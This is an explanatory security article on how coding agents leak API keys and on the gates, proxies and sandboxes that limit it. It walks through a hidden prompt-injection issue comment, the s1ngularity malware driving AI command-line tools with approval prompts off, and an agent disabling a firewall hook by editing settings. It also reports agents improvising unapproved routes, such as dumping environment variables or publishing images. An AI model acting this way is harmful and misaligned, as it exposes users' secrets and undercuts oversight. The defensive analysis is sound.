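# Open-source egress firewalls and shell-access controls that keep coding agents from leaking API keys

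## How a coding agent can leak an API key

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run shell commands to complete a task. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google, all of which can run in a terminal on a developer's machine. The developer types a request, such as "fix the failing login test", and the program passes it to the model. The model generates an action, and the program carries it out and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

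The machine a coding agent runs on usually holds secrets, which are strings that grant access to whoever has them. One kind is an API key, which a program sends with each request to identify its account to a service. Anyone who copies the key can spend that account's money or read its data until the owner revokes it. Developers have therefore built tools that sit between the agent and the shell or the network. A command gate checks each shell command before it runs, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An egress firewall controls outbound connections.

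### Where the keys are

API keys are mostly stored in environment variables, .env files and credential files. Environment variables are named values that the operating system attaches to a running program. A .env file is a plain text file in the project folder that lists such variables for the application to load at startup. Command-line tools keep their logins in credential files at predictable locations in the home directory, such as the folder for SSH keys. A newer location is the configuration of MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol.

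The best measurement of how many secrets a working machine holds comes from data stolen by malware. In November 2025, Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and collected secrets from the machines it infected. GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, re-scanned the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 unique secrets, according to its yearly report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). At least 3,760 still worked, and each of those appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so a developer who removes a key from one .env file may well leave seven copies behind. GitGuardian puts the share of machines with more than ten secrets at 44 percent on its web page and at about 30 percent in the full report; the published histogram supports the higher figure. The machines are not a random sample, and 59 percent of them were build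 servers, not personal computers.

Commands that an agent starts can usually reach all of this. On Unix-like systems, every new process receives a copy of its parent's environment, so a key that the developer loaded into the shell passes to an agent started there, and then to any test runner the agent starts. A post on DEV Community points out that the kernel does not distinguish harmless variables from sensitive ones. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting that gives commands only the variables on a list. Without such a filter, theft from the environment is hard to notice afterwards, because reading a variable leaves no trace in the record of file accesses, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes. Files are exposed too, because the agent runs under the developer's own user account and can open whatever the developer can.

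### A key, an issue comment and four places to stop the leak

For example, a developer might keep a model provider's API key in the .env file of a small web application. The application's repository is public, so anyone can comment on its issues. A stranger comments on a bug report and includes an instruction to read the .env file and send the key to a certain server. The instruction is invisible on the page but present in the text an agent receives. When the developer asks the agent to fix the bug, the agent fetches the issue, including the hidden instruction.

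Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions in text it was meant to read as data, such as a stranger's comment. It works because the developer's request and the stranger's comment both reach the model as text, and no marking reliably settles whose instructions to follow. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark of ten defences, none of which proved robust. When an injection causes data to leave a machine for someone who should not have it, the leak is called exfiltration.

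Four things have to happen before the stranger has the key, and a tool can step in at any of them.

- **Reading the secret.** A rule can deny the agent access to the .env file. Credential injection goes further and keeps the real key outside the agent's environment, where a proxy adds it to approved requests. The difficulty is that the application may need a key to run its tests, so a bare refusal can also block the work the developer asked for.
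- **Running the command.** A command gate can refuse the command that would send the key, or show it to the developer for approval. But a command's text may reveal little about its effect. "Run the tests" is a harmless line, and the test file can contain anything.
- **Opening the connection.** An egress firewall can hold an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and refuse everything else or refer it to a person. The stranger's server is not on the list, so the attempt fails whichever command made it. This does nothing about permitted destinations that accept uploads.
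- **The content that is sent.** Content scanning, which security products call data loss prevention or DLP, searches outbound data for strings that look like secrets. It can catch a key on its way to a permitted site. It has to be able to see the data, and it has to recognise the key if someone has encoded it or cut it in pieces.

Each control also needs a rule for when it cannot decide whether to allow an action, for example because the scanner has crashed. Blocking the action in that case is called failing closed.

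Least privilege means giving a process or a credential only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them, so a stolen key can do less damage. It also limits a harm that leak controls don't address, because an agent that never sees a key can still misuse the access the key provides, for example by deleting data through an approved connection. Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a credential vault, rated eight threats before and after adding such a vault. The risk of a key going to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4, while the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the vendor's own judgements, not measurements, but it is hard to dispute that a vault reduces the first risk more than the second.

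### What a proxy can see

An egress firewall is usually a forward proxy, a program that receives the agent's outbound requests and passes them on to their destinations. The proxy can read all unencrypted HTTP traffic, but nearly all services now use HTTPS, which encrypts traffic with a protocol called TLS. For HTTPS, the client first sends the proxy a CONNECT request naming the host it wants to reach. The proxy connects to that host and relays bytes in both directions, while the client and host agree on encryption keys that the proxy does not have. The proxy can read the hostname and measure roughly how much data passes, but it cannot read the page address, headers or body, which is where a stolen key would be.

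An ordinary proxy can enforce an allowlist but cannot scan encrypted content. A proxy that uses TLS interception can, because it ends the encrypted connection itself, reads or alters the request, and encrypts it again on a second connection to the real host. It can also add a key to an HTTPS request on the way out. The client would normally reject the connection because the proxy is not the site it asked for, so an administrator installs the proxy's own certificate authority on the agent's machine, and programs there then accept the certificates the proxy issues. TLS interception requires more certificate management, and the proxy handles every password and key in readable form.

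Either kind of proxy only works on traffic that reaches it. Programs commonly find their proxy through environment variables, but Anthropic warns in its deployment guide that some programs ignore them. The built-in fetch function of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript runtime, ignores them by default. Programs can therefore bypass a firewall that relies on these variables unless a lower layer blocks every direct connection.

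A sandbox is an environment, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits which files and networks a process can reach. A process sandbox runs a command as an ordinary process, but the operating system blocks its access to certain files and network connections. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, every further process the command starts inherits the same limits. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network but shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let the program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so escaping it requires a flaw in the virtualisation software.

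In the running example, how strongly the agent is isolated matters less than which files it can read. The .env file is in the project folder, the one folder the agent must have. A virtual machine with that folder mounted and an open network would leak the key as readily as a laptop with no sandbox.

### Hostile text, careless users and improvised routes

Hostile text like the issue comment can arrive in anything an agent reads, including web pages, a package's README file or tool output. In these cases an attacker is targeting the agent, so the defender has to expect attempts to bypass any control in place.

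Users also leak keys themselves. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), which covers 230,935 recorded sessions with security-testing agents, the most common form of credential leak was an operator pasting a .env file into the prompt. An allowlist can't prevent this, because the key travels to the model's provider over a connection the agent needs to work. Product features can make careless leaks easier. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in public copies of a Claude Code settings file. Claude Code saves approved commands in that file, some of the commands contained keys, and developers committed the file to their repositories. Malware can also trick users. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Cisco found that the most popular community "skill" on one marketplace,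 a package of instructions and scripts for agents, was malware that stole credentials while also doing its advertised job.

An agent can also leak secrets without an attacker or a user mistake, when it meets an obstacle and finishes its task by a route nobody approved. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the machine's environment variables instead, and exposed live passwords. In a larger case, developers asked agents to attach screenshots to proposed changes, and the agents resorted to workarounds that made the images public (Ticong, 2026, *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub*). Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) observes that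 agents similarly act through whatever credentials they can find, including ones that nobody meant to give them.

These causes need different remedies. Training a model to resist injected instructions does little for a user who pastes a key, and an agent may still improvise even if its user is careful. The main argument for controls on files and connections is that they apply whatever the reason an agent tries to read a file or open a connection.

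### The s1ngularity compromise

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account by Strumpflohner, traces the attack to a flaw in an automated GitHub workflow, which the attackers used to steal the token for publishing the project's packages. The malicious versions stayed up for four hours according to that account, and for just over five according to Kurmi (2025). Kurmi called the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft.

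Installing the package started a script that collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens without using an agent. The script then looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q, started any it found with approval prompts switched off, and asked for a list of files likely to be of interest. It uploaded what it had gathered to a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories. About half of the secrets were still valid at the time. In a second wave, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public, at least 6,700 by one count and 10,767 by another. These repositories held many more secrets.

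The plain script did most of the damage, and the AI tools contributed little. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by a cloud security company, finds that the tools delivered files in under a quarter of cases, and that about 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets. GitGuardian found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested list, and attributed this largely to models refusing. In Wiz's breakdown, almost a quarter of the Claude runs ended in refusal, but almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because the tool could not look outside its working folder. Other tools had no credit or a broken configuration, and many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Agents have become far more capable since August 2025. Bungled searches are therefore the least likely of these failures to protect anyone again, whereas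 the folder restriction would work just as well against a better model.

Egress firewalls would have had trouble stopping this attack. The data went to GitHub, which most developers would have on their allowlist, and the script had encoded it twice, which would defeat a scanner that looks only for keys in their plain form. Keeping the secrets where the script couldn't read them would have worked better. A sandbox also confines the script if the agent runs the installation inside it. But if the developer runs the installation in an ordinary terminal, the script is outside every control placed around the agent and can start a new copy of the agent with settings the script chooses.

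### How often keys leak

Most keys leak without malware. GitGuardian reported in March 2026 that it found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits from 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. Of these, 1.28 million were keys for AI services, up 81 percent. MCP configuration files exposed 24,008 unique secrets, which GitGuardian blames partly on setup guides with instructions to write keys directly into those files.

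One widely repeated comparison from GitGuardian's report is that 3.2 percent of commits co-authored by Claude Code contained a secret, against 1.5 percent of all public commits. By month, the Claude Code rate peaked in August 2025 at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, level with human authors. The claim that AI-assisted code leaks twice as many secrets was therefore fair in mid-2025 but not by the end of the year. The monthly trend seems safer to rely on than the yearly average, because an average of 3.2 percent cannot exceed the worst month if both count the same thing. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as human ones for much of the year, which leaves more room for a stray key, and GitGuardian stresses that a developer still decides what to accept and push.

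These numbers also cover only keys that someone wrote into code and pushed to GitHub, usually over a connection that any egress firewall would permit. Nobody has a comparable count of keys that an agent sends to a stranger's server while it works, as in the running example. Those keys never appear in a commit, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security in AI-written software, notes that repository scanning misses leaks of this kind.

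A key leaked by either path tends to keep working for years. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. Attackers can also act quickly. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), which GitGuardian sponsored, describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked secret, signed in with it, and was pulling data from the victim's cloud key store five minutes after the search began.

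## Claude Code's permission rules: approving commands one at a time

Claude Code launched with a command gate as its main protection. The agent could read files freely, but the developer had to approve every file write, shell command and network request, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic thought this would work because most users are developers, who can read a shell command and judge what it would do. Other coding agents have similar gates. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) describes their shared design, in which a gate splits the command text into simple commands, compares them with its rules, and returns "allow", "deny" or, to leave the choice to a person, "ask".

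### Rules, precedence and hooks

Developers can write rules into a settings file by hand, or let Claude Code add them when they answer a prompt. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists four places for settings. User settings are in the developer's home directory. Project settings, which are for sharing with a team, and local settings, which are for one developer, are in separate files in the project's .claude folder. An organisation can also deploy managed settings to its developers.

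Claude Code checks each command against its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A narrow deny rule therefore overrides a broad allow rule that covers the same command. If no rule matches, Claude Code in its default mode usually asks the user for approval.

Here is a five-line policy for the small web application with an API key in its .env file, in simplified notation:

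```
1  deny   any command that names .env
2  ask    git push ...
3  allow  cat ...
4  allow  gh issue view ...
5  allow  npm test
```

While fixing the bug, the agent might propose these four commands:

| Command | Purpose | Matching lines | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gh issue view 42` | Fetch the bug report | 4 | Allow |
| `cat .env` | Print the file with the key | 1 and 3 | Deny, because deny outranks allow |
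| `npm test` | Run the test suite | 5 | Allow |
| `git push` | Upload the finished commits | 2 | Ask |

The first command fetches the stranger's comment with its hidden instruction. Line 4 allows it because the agent has to read the issue to fix the bug, and a rule about commands doesn't control what the fetched text contains. Line 1 blocks the second command, which would print the .env file. But the third command, `npm test`, opens the same file, because it starts the application, which loads .env at startup. The permission check compares only the words `npm test` with line 5 and doesn't examine the test files, which the agent may have edited a minute earlier. For `git push`, the developer gets a prompt showing the command, and has to look through the commits separately to find out whether any of them contains a key.

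A command that openly sent the key to the stranger's server without naming the .env file would match none of the five lines. Claude Code would show the developer an approval prompt, and whether the key leaked would depend on how carefully the developer read it.

Claude Code also supports hooks, which are programs it runs at fixed points in its work. They can make checks that patterns can't express, such as working out which file a path really leads to. A PreToolUse hook runs before each tool call, which is any single action the model requests, such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page. The hook receives the proposed call and can refuse it. But because it runs before the command does, it has the same problem with `npm test` as the five-line policy.

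### What a 93 percent approval rate shows

Users approved roughly 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. The company treats this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. It reports that the problem appeared within weeks.

That reading is plausible, but the 93 percent approval rate isn't enough to establish it. Anthropic does not report how many harmful commands users approved or how many they refused. If nearly everything the agent proposed was harmless, a perfectly attentive developer would also approve nearly everything. If 2 prompts in 1,000 concern a dangerous command, a developer who catches both and one who catches neither will have approval rates only 0.2 percentage points apart. The share of dangerous commands that people stop would be a more useful measure, but nobody seems to have published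 it.

In the same data, experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users and also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They appear to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. This may be a sensible way to catch an agent that is rewriting the wrong module, but it works badly against leaks, because sending a key takes only one request, which has already gone out by the time the user interrupts.

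Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with an operating-system sandbox, where the agent can work with few prompts, and with auto mode, where a classifier handles many of the approvals. The classifier is a model that sorts proposed actions into safe and unsafe. By Anthropic's figures, auto mode catches roughly 83 percent of "overeager" behaviours before they execute. These are actions that go beyond what the user asked for, as when the assistant dumped a machine's environment variables because it couldn't find its configuration file.

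The 83 percent and 93 percent figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of bad actions caught and the second is the share of all prompts approved. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly — Issue 011*, reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, considers auto mode significantly safer in practice than manual approval. Cherny may well be right, given how people treat repetitive prompts, but the claim is hard to check without a catch rate for human approvers.

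The 83 percent is also a catch rate for an agent that oversteps without an attacker. An attacker can reword hidden instructions until one version passes, so the figure probably overstates the protection against attacks. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), an article on a German technology site, warns that auto mode is not a complete solution. It points to an earlier story about a prompt injection that broke the mode. That story's headline contrasts 0.00 percent in testing with 80 percent under attack.

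### Remembered approvals and the secrets in them

A developer can avoid repeated prompts for a command by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again". Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that Claude Code then saves the exact command, including any password in it, as an allow rule in the project's `.claude/settings.local.json`.

In *Coding Agents Are Leaking Your Secrets to GitHub* (November 2026), Apiiro reports searching public GitHub from 1 to 3 November and finding 104,185 copies of this settings file in 103,617 repositories. Of the copies, 1,122 (1.1 percent) held at least one real secret, and together they held 1,379 distinct secrets.

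According to Reed, Apiiro counted a credential as "real" if it was a key in a known provider's format or a password next to the address of a public host. In both cases, an AI reviewer also had to accept it. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports 636 of the first kind and 743 of the second. Apiiro did not try any of the credentials or connect to any of the hosts, so the number that still worked is unknown, although one organisation confirmed after a warning that its key was live. Other evidence suggests this was not an isolated case. Reed cites a count by Truffle Security, which makes a secret scanner, of 2,655 working keys in the configuration files of AI coding tools since January 2025.

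The 1.1 percent is a share of settings files that had already reached public GitHub. The share of Claude Code users who leaked something would be lower if most settings files stay private, as they should. The figure also excludes secrets in private copies, which malware on the developer's machine can read. Lakera, an AI security company, found a higher rate in a smaller count. It monitored about 46,500 npm packages and found 428 that contained the settings file. Of those files, 33, or roughly one in 13, held live credentials, according to the bdtechtalks article *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*. The rates may differ because the two counts covered different kinds of project or used different methods.

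More than a third of the 1,379 secrets Apiiro found give direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 administrative keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. The secrets also include 43 logins to public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. The files with secrets had been in their repositories for a median of 217 days. Apiiro found another 734 secrets that remained only in older versions of the file, where anyone with a copy of the repository can still read them. Adding the shared settings files and saved agent transcripts brings the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

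KIberblick reports that one in ten files above 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files below 500 bytes. We would expect this if each remembered command adds a small chance of saving a password.

How the files became public is in dispute. When Claude Code creates the local settings file in a git repository, it adds the file to that machine's git ignore list. The list is not copied with the project, so it gives no protection on a second machine, and git's ignore rules do not affect a file that is already committed. Cherny thinks people created and committed the exposed copies by hand. Apiiro traced 1,105 affected repositories and found 539 in which a commit co-authored by Claude had changed the file. As Reed notes, neither account establishes how each copy got to GitHub. Claude may have been updating a file that a person had committed months before.

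Apiiro reproduced the storage of approved commands with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so the program causes it and a better model would not fix it. Among the 16 coding agents that Apiiro compared, only Claude Code wrote the complete approved command to a project file by default. Developers had reported the behaviour since August 2025, and Apiiro says Anthropic answered none of four such reports. After the study came out, Cherny said that Claude Code had not been removing secrets and that the team was considering a basic scan for them, but he gave no date.

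The secret scanners Gitleaks and TruffleHog flagged 564 and 643 of the 1,122 files, respectively, and both missed 215. These tools mostly search for the known formats of provider keys, and a database password in the middle of a command can look like any other word. People may also have had little reason to worry about the file. UpGuard, a security company that studied 18,470 Claude settings files from public repositories, described such files as containing no credentials.

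Apiiro recommends approving a pattern, such as all the project's npm scripts, so that no literal command ends up in the file. This weakens the approval check, because a pattern also permits commands the developer has never seen. Using a variable name such as `$DB_URL` in an exact command keeps the password out of the file and still permits only that command. The password still has to be in the environment when the command runs, where other commands may be able to read it. Anyone who finds a secret in the file should replace the secret first, because deleting the file leaves copies in the repository's history and in other people's clones.

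### Who can write the policy

An agent may be able to edit a settings file in the project folder. In *La allowlist que igual deja salir el .env*, Torassa (2026) describes how this ability undermined VT-Agent-Firewall, Torassa's open-source gate. The firewall runs as a PreToolUse hook in Claude Code and Codex, or as a proxy in front of an MCP server, and refuses any call that its policy does not permit. Torassa designed it assuming that an attacker already controls the model, so only the checks around the model can be trusted.

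Before version 0.4.0, the hook protected its own policy and log but not the host program's settings, which determine whether the hook runs. An agent with permission to write in the project folder could therefore switch the firewall off for the next session. When Torassa tried this on a test project with a fake key, the next session started without the firewall and the agent read the .env file without a prompt. The rules could also change without an edit, because agents often switch git branches and another branch may carry a different version of the policy file.

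Version 0.4.0 refuses changes to the host's settings files, including files that don't exist yet, because creating one can disable the hook. A user can also record a hash of the policy, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. If the policy no longer matches the hash, the hook refuses every call until a person has reviewed the new version and recorded its hash. The hash must be stored outside the project, in user or managed settings. Otherwise, whoever rewrote the policy could also rewrite the hash.

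Torassa fixed a related weakness. The firewall cuts off network access for a session that has touched a protected file, but each tool call starts the hook as a new process, which had no record of earlier calls. The hook now reads that record from a protected file, and if it can't, it treats every session as having touched a secret.

The other flaw Torassa describes is that the allowlist policy checked only the destination's name, so a secret could leave in a request to a permitted documentation site. The new version also compares outgoing requests with the values in the secret files. Torassa's tests used a synthetic project, so they confirm that the fixes work on the cases that prompted them but provide little evidence of how the firewall would hold up against a determined attacker.

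Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the developer had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a repository included a settings file that defined a hook. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder, so opening a stranger's repository was enough to run the hook. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code wait to read project settings until the developer accepts the trust prompt.

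A hook can't fully protect its own settings because it checks only the calls the agent makes. If an approved test suite rewrites a settings file, there is no further call for the hook to check. Reliably blocking those writes requires a control that also covers the programs a command starts, such as a sandbox.

### ShellPlan: parsing a command once

A gate can interpret a command differently from the shell that runs it, even if nobody can tamper with the gate's policy. Li counts 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 on ways around shell approval in coding agents. Of these, 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and 58 are spread over ten others, including Claude Code. The count covers reported flaws of any cause and doesn't measure how often attackers used them.

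The mismatch arises because the gate parses and approves the command, then passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. A better parser in the gate makes mismatches rarer but can't rule them out. Li's proposed fix, ShellPlan, removes the second parse.

ShellPlan compiles the command into a plan that lists the programs to start, their arguments and the files to open. It supports only a strict subset of Bash, the most common Linux shell, and refers everything outside that subset to a person. It then checks the plan against the policy. For 20 common utilities, it also specifies which options and arguments it accepts, because a program that people use for reading may have an option that writes a file or starts another program. An earlier prototype without these specifications let through 32 of 55 test cases of that kind. For commands that use git, ShellPlan also checks the repository's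 configuration, which can name other programs for git to run.

If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts each program directly through the execve system call, without passing the text to a shell. Some arguments are unknown until this point, such as variables or patterns that match all files with a certain ending. ShellPlan fills these in and checks the result again before starting the program. Approval never loosens the sandbox, so the sandbox's limits still apply if the gate makes a mistake.

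Li proves that every process ShellPlan starts directly is either part of the approved plan or one of a few fixed, read-only checks. A second theorem limits the files and programs that an approved plan can touch. It applies only to utilities with a specification and assumes that they behave as specified. It doesn't cover npm because npm runs the project's own code, so `npm test` in the five-line policy would be about as large a gap under ShellPlan as it was before.

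To measure the drawbacks, Li gave each of ten models nine attack tasks and ten benign tasks under four conditions. No one was available to approve commands, so any command that a gate referred to a person failed, and the agent could try another way.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Benign tasks completed (of 100) | Median gate time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 93 | none |
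| Gate from an existing agent | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Remote language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

The time is negligible, and the lost work is mostly a problem for smaller models. The six frontier models completed 56 of 60 benign tasks with ShellPlan and all 60 without a gate, while the four smaller models dropped from 33 of 40 to 18. When ShellPlan blocked a command, the stronger models could usually rewrite it in a form that passed. The prompts for four of the ten benign tasks also deliberately included requests for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. On the other six, which were standard development tasks, the models completed 49 of 60 with ShellPlan and 53 without a gate, so the overall result of 74 out of 100 probably overstates how disruptive the tool would be in ordinary use.

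ShellPlan did less well on recorded sessions from real agents. On 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, it admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, about 75 percent. On 12 sessions with OpenHands, another open-source agent, it admitted none of 108, because OpenHands began every command by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't yet support. A developer using that combination would get a prompt for every command and suffer approval fatigue as a result. Li suggests tracking the working directory as an extension. Li plans to release the code once the paper is published and a 90-day disclosure period that began on 22 November 2026 has ended.

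ShellPlan protects API keys less well than its attack results might suggest. Li's threat model excludes confidentiality, and the attacks tested tried to change files or start forbidden programs. The read-only policy in those tests lets an agent print files and environment variables, so a developer who wants to keep a key from the model still has to write a rule that blocks access to it.

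## Claude Code and Codex CLI: a sandbox with a filtering proxy

Unlike a command gate, a sandbox keeps applying its limits while `npm test` runs. Claude Code has had one since October 2025, when Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced it and sandbox-runtime, the open-source package behind it. Anyone can audit the package or use it for another agent. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, for example, requires it in custom images for the company's agent platform. Codex CLI has a similar sandbox with different defaults.

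### One command through sandbox-runtime

Suppose the agent in the running example finds that a package is missing and runs `npm install`, which downloads from registry.npmjs.org. With the sandbox on, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes roughly this sequence:

1. Claude Code runs a proxy on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox, and puts the proxy's address in the command's environment variables.
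2. Claude Code starts `npm install` under the operating system's restrictions. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, a built-in framework in which the kernel checks a process's file and network operations against a profile. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, an open-source program that gives a process its own restricted view of the files and, here, a private network with no connection to the real one.
3. npm reads the variables and asks the proxy to connect to registry.npmjs.org. On Linux, the request leaves the private network through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine.
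4. The proxy compares the hostname with the allowed and denied domains. If the name is on neither list, Claude Code in its default mode asks the developer.
5. The proxy looks up the host's address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. These include the one at which cloud servers can fetch their own credentials.
6. The proxy relays the encrypted traffic in both directions. If the package has an install script, the script runs under the same limits as npm.

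Programs that ignore the proxy variables have no direct route out of this sandbox, so their connections fail, even to an allowed host. Anthropic gives plain ssh and most database drivers as examples. Blocking these connections is safer than letting them bypass the proxy, but a test suite can break even when the allowlist includes every host it needs.

The sandbox also prevents an approved test suite from rewriting the hooks' settings, which hooks alone can't do. Sandboxed commands can write in the project folder but not to Claude Code's settings files, its hooks folder or the project's MCP configuration. Developers can't exempt any of these paths, and can remove the protection only by turning off file isolation altogether.

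According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an early version of sandbox-runtime didn't properly enforce its network limit if the policy named no allowed domains, so a developer who wanted to block all traffic could end up blocking none. Version 0.0.16 fixed this in December 2025. The advisory attributes the flaw to a bug in the sandboxing logic. The code seems to have treated an empty list as if there were no list, which is a common mistake. Developers can easily check for it by running a network command that the sandbox should block.

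### The defaults

These are the defaults in Anthropic's current documentation:

| What | Default |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the developer turns it on |
| Reading files | Most of the machine, including credential files such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials` |
| Writing files | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added |
| Environment variables | Inherited from Claude Code, including any secrets |
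| Network | Only through the proxy, with an empty allowlist |

So a sandboxed command can read nearly every key on the machine, and the network limit is almost the only protection against leaks. That limit depends on Claude Code's permission mode. In the default mode, Claude Code asks the developer about each unlisted host. In `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips permission prompts, it allows unlisted hosts automatically.

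This combination seems easy to choose by accident, because a developer who has just turned on a sandbox may well feel safe enough to turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, turning them off opens the network unless a stricter setting is on. The agent can then rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox without a prompt. File writes are still limited for commands that stay inside the sandbox, but very little would stop a key from leaving.

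The sandbox can also be off when the developer believes it is on. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if bubblewrap isn't installed or the machine runs native Windows. Anthropic says Claude Code shows a warning when this happens. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead of running the commands unsandboxed.

### Settings that protect credentials

Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the developer has to name each one. A `deny` entry in the sandbox's `credentials` setting stops sandboxed commands from reading a file, or removes a variable from their environment. A project's settings can add `deny` entries but can't remove those set by the user or the organisation. The `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting hides the home directory from sandboxed commands, with some exceptions. This protects SSH and cloud keys but not the `.env`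 file inside the project.

Claude Code offers a `mask` mode, a form of credential injection, for applications that need their key to run the tests. The command receives a placeholder that lasts for one session. When the command sends a request containing the placeholder to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.

Masking requires TLS interception, which is enabled by an experimental setting called `tlsTerminate`. If that setting is off, the server receives the placeholder unchanged and the login fails, but the real key isn't exposed. Claude Code also ignores `mask` entries in a repository's settings files, because each entry authorises the proxy to send a real key to a destination, and settings in an untrusted repository shouldn't control where keys are sent.

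Each entry can have an `injectHosts` field that lists the hosts allowed to receive the real key. If the developer leaves it out, the proxy inserts the key in requests to every allowed host. In the running example, GitHub is an allowed host, and anyone can read the project's issues there. If an injected instruction had the agent post the placeholder in a comment, a proxy with no `injectHosts` limit might replace it with the real key and make the key public. With a limit that excludes GitHub, GitHub would receive only the meaningless placeholder.

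Masking has a few other gaps:

- **Files on macOS.** On Linux, commands read a copy of the file with a placeholder in it. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file completely, so tools that need it stop working. Masked environment variables don't have this restriction.
- **Part of a file.** A developer can give a pattern that picks out the secret and leaves the rest of the file readable. If the pattern matches nothing, the default is to skip the entry, and commands can then read the real file. Anthropic recommends `deny` where the pattern might miss a secret.
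- **Amazon's cloud.** Requests to AWS carry a signature computed from the secret key, so swapping the key into the request isn't enough. The proxy computes a new signature with the real key. It can't do this for some kinds of request, such as streaming uploads, and those fail.

### What runs outside the sandbox

The sandbox covers shell commands only. Everything else in Claude Code follows other rules or none:

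- **File and web tools.** Claude Code has its own tools for reading files and fetching web pages, which follow the permission rules. The sandbox's `denyRead` setting doesn't stop the Read tool, and its `allowedDomains` list doesn't limit WebFetch.
- **Hooks and local MCP servers.** These run with the developer's full access, as do smaller helpers such as the command that fills the status line.
- **Mods.** These are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code.
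- **Some shell commands.** Commands that the developer types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run unsandboxed. So do commands on an exclusion list, and commands that the agent gets permission to rerun outside.

An agent can read a key and send it out without running a shell command. If a developer puts .env in `denyRead` and leaves the allowlist empty, the agent can still open the file with the Read tool and request a web page whose address contains the key. Whether the key leaks then depends on the permission rules for those two tools, though the developer might reasonably assume the sandbox prevents it. A permission rule that denies Read on .env is a better way to block access to the file, because Claude Code applies it to the Read tool and also merges it into the sandbox's configuration.

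MCP servers are harder to fix this way because many need both a key and a network connection. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process, including its hooks and MCP servers, inside either sandbox-runtime, a container, or a virtual machine.

When the sandbox blocks a command, the model can ask to rerun it without the sandbox. In the default mode the developer gets a prompt, unless an existing allow rule already covers the command. An old "allow curl" rule, for example, would let curl run outside the sandbox with no prompt. Anthropic acknowledges the underlying weakness: a privileged process outside the sandbox controls whether each command is sandboxed. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired developer's approval can result in an exception. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes the option to rerun commands without the sandbox.

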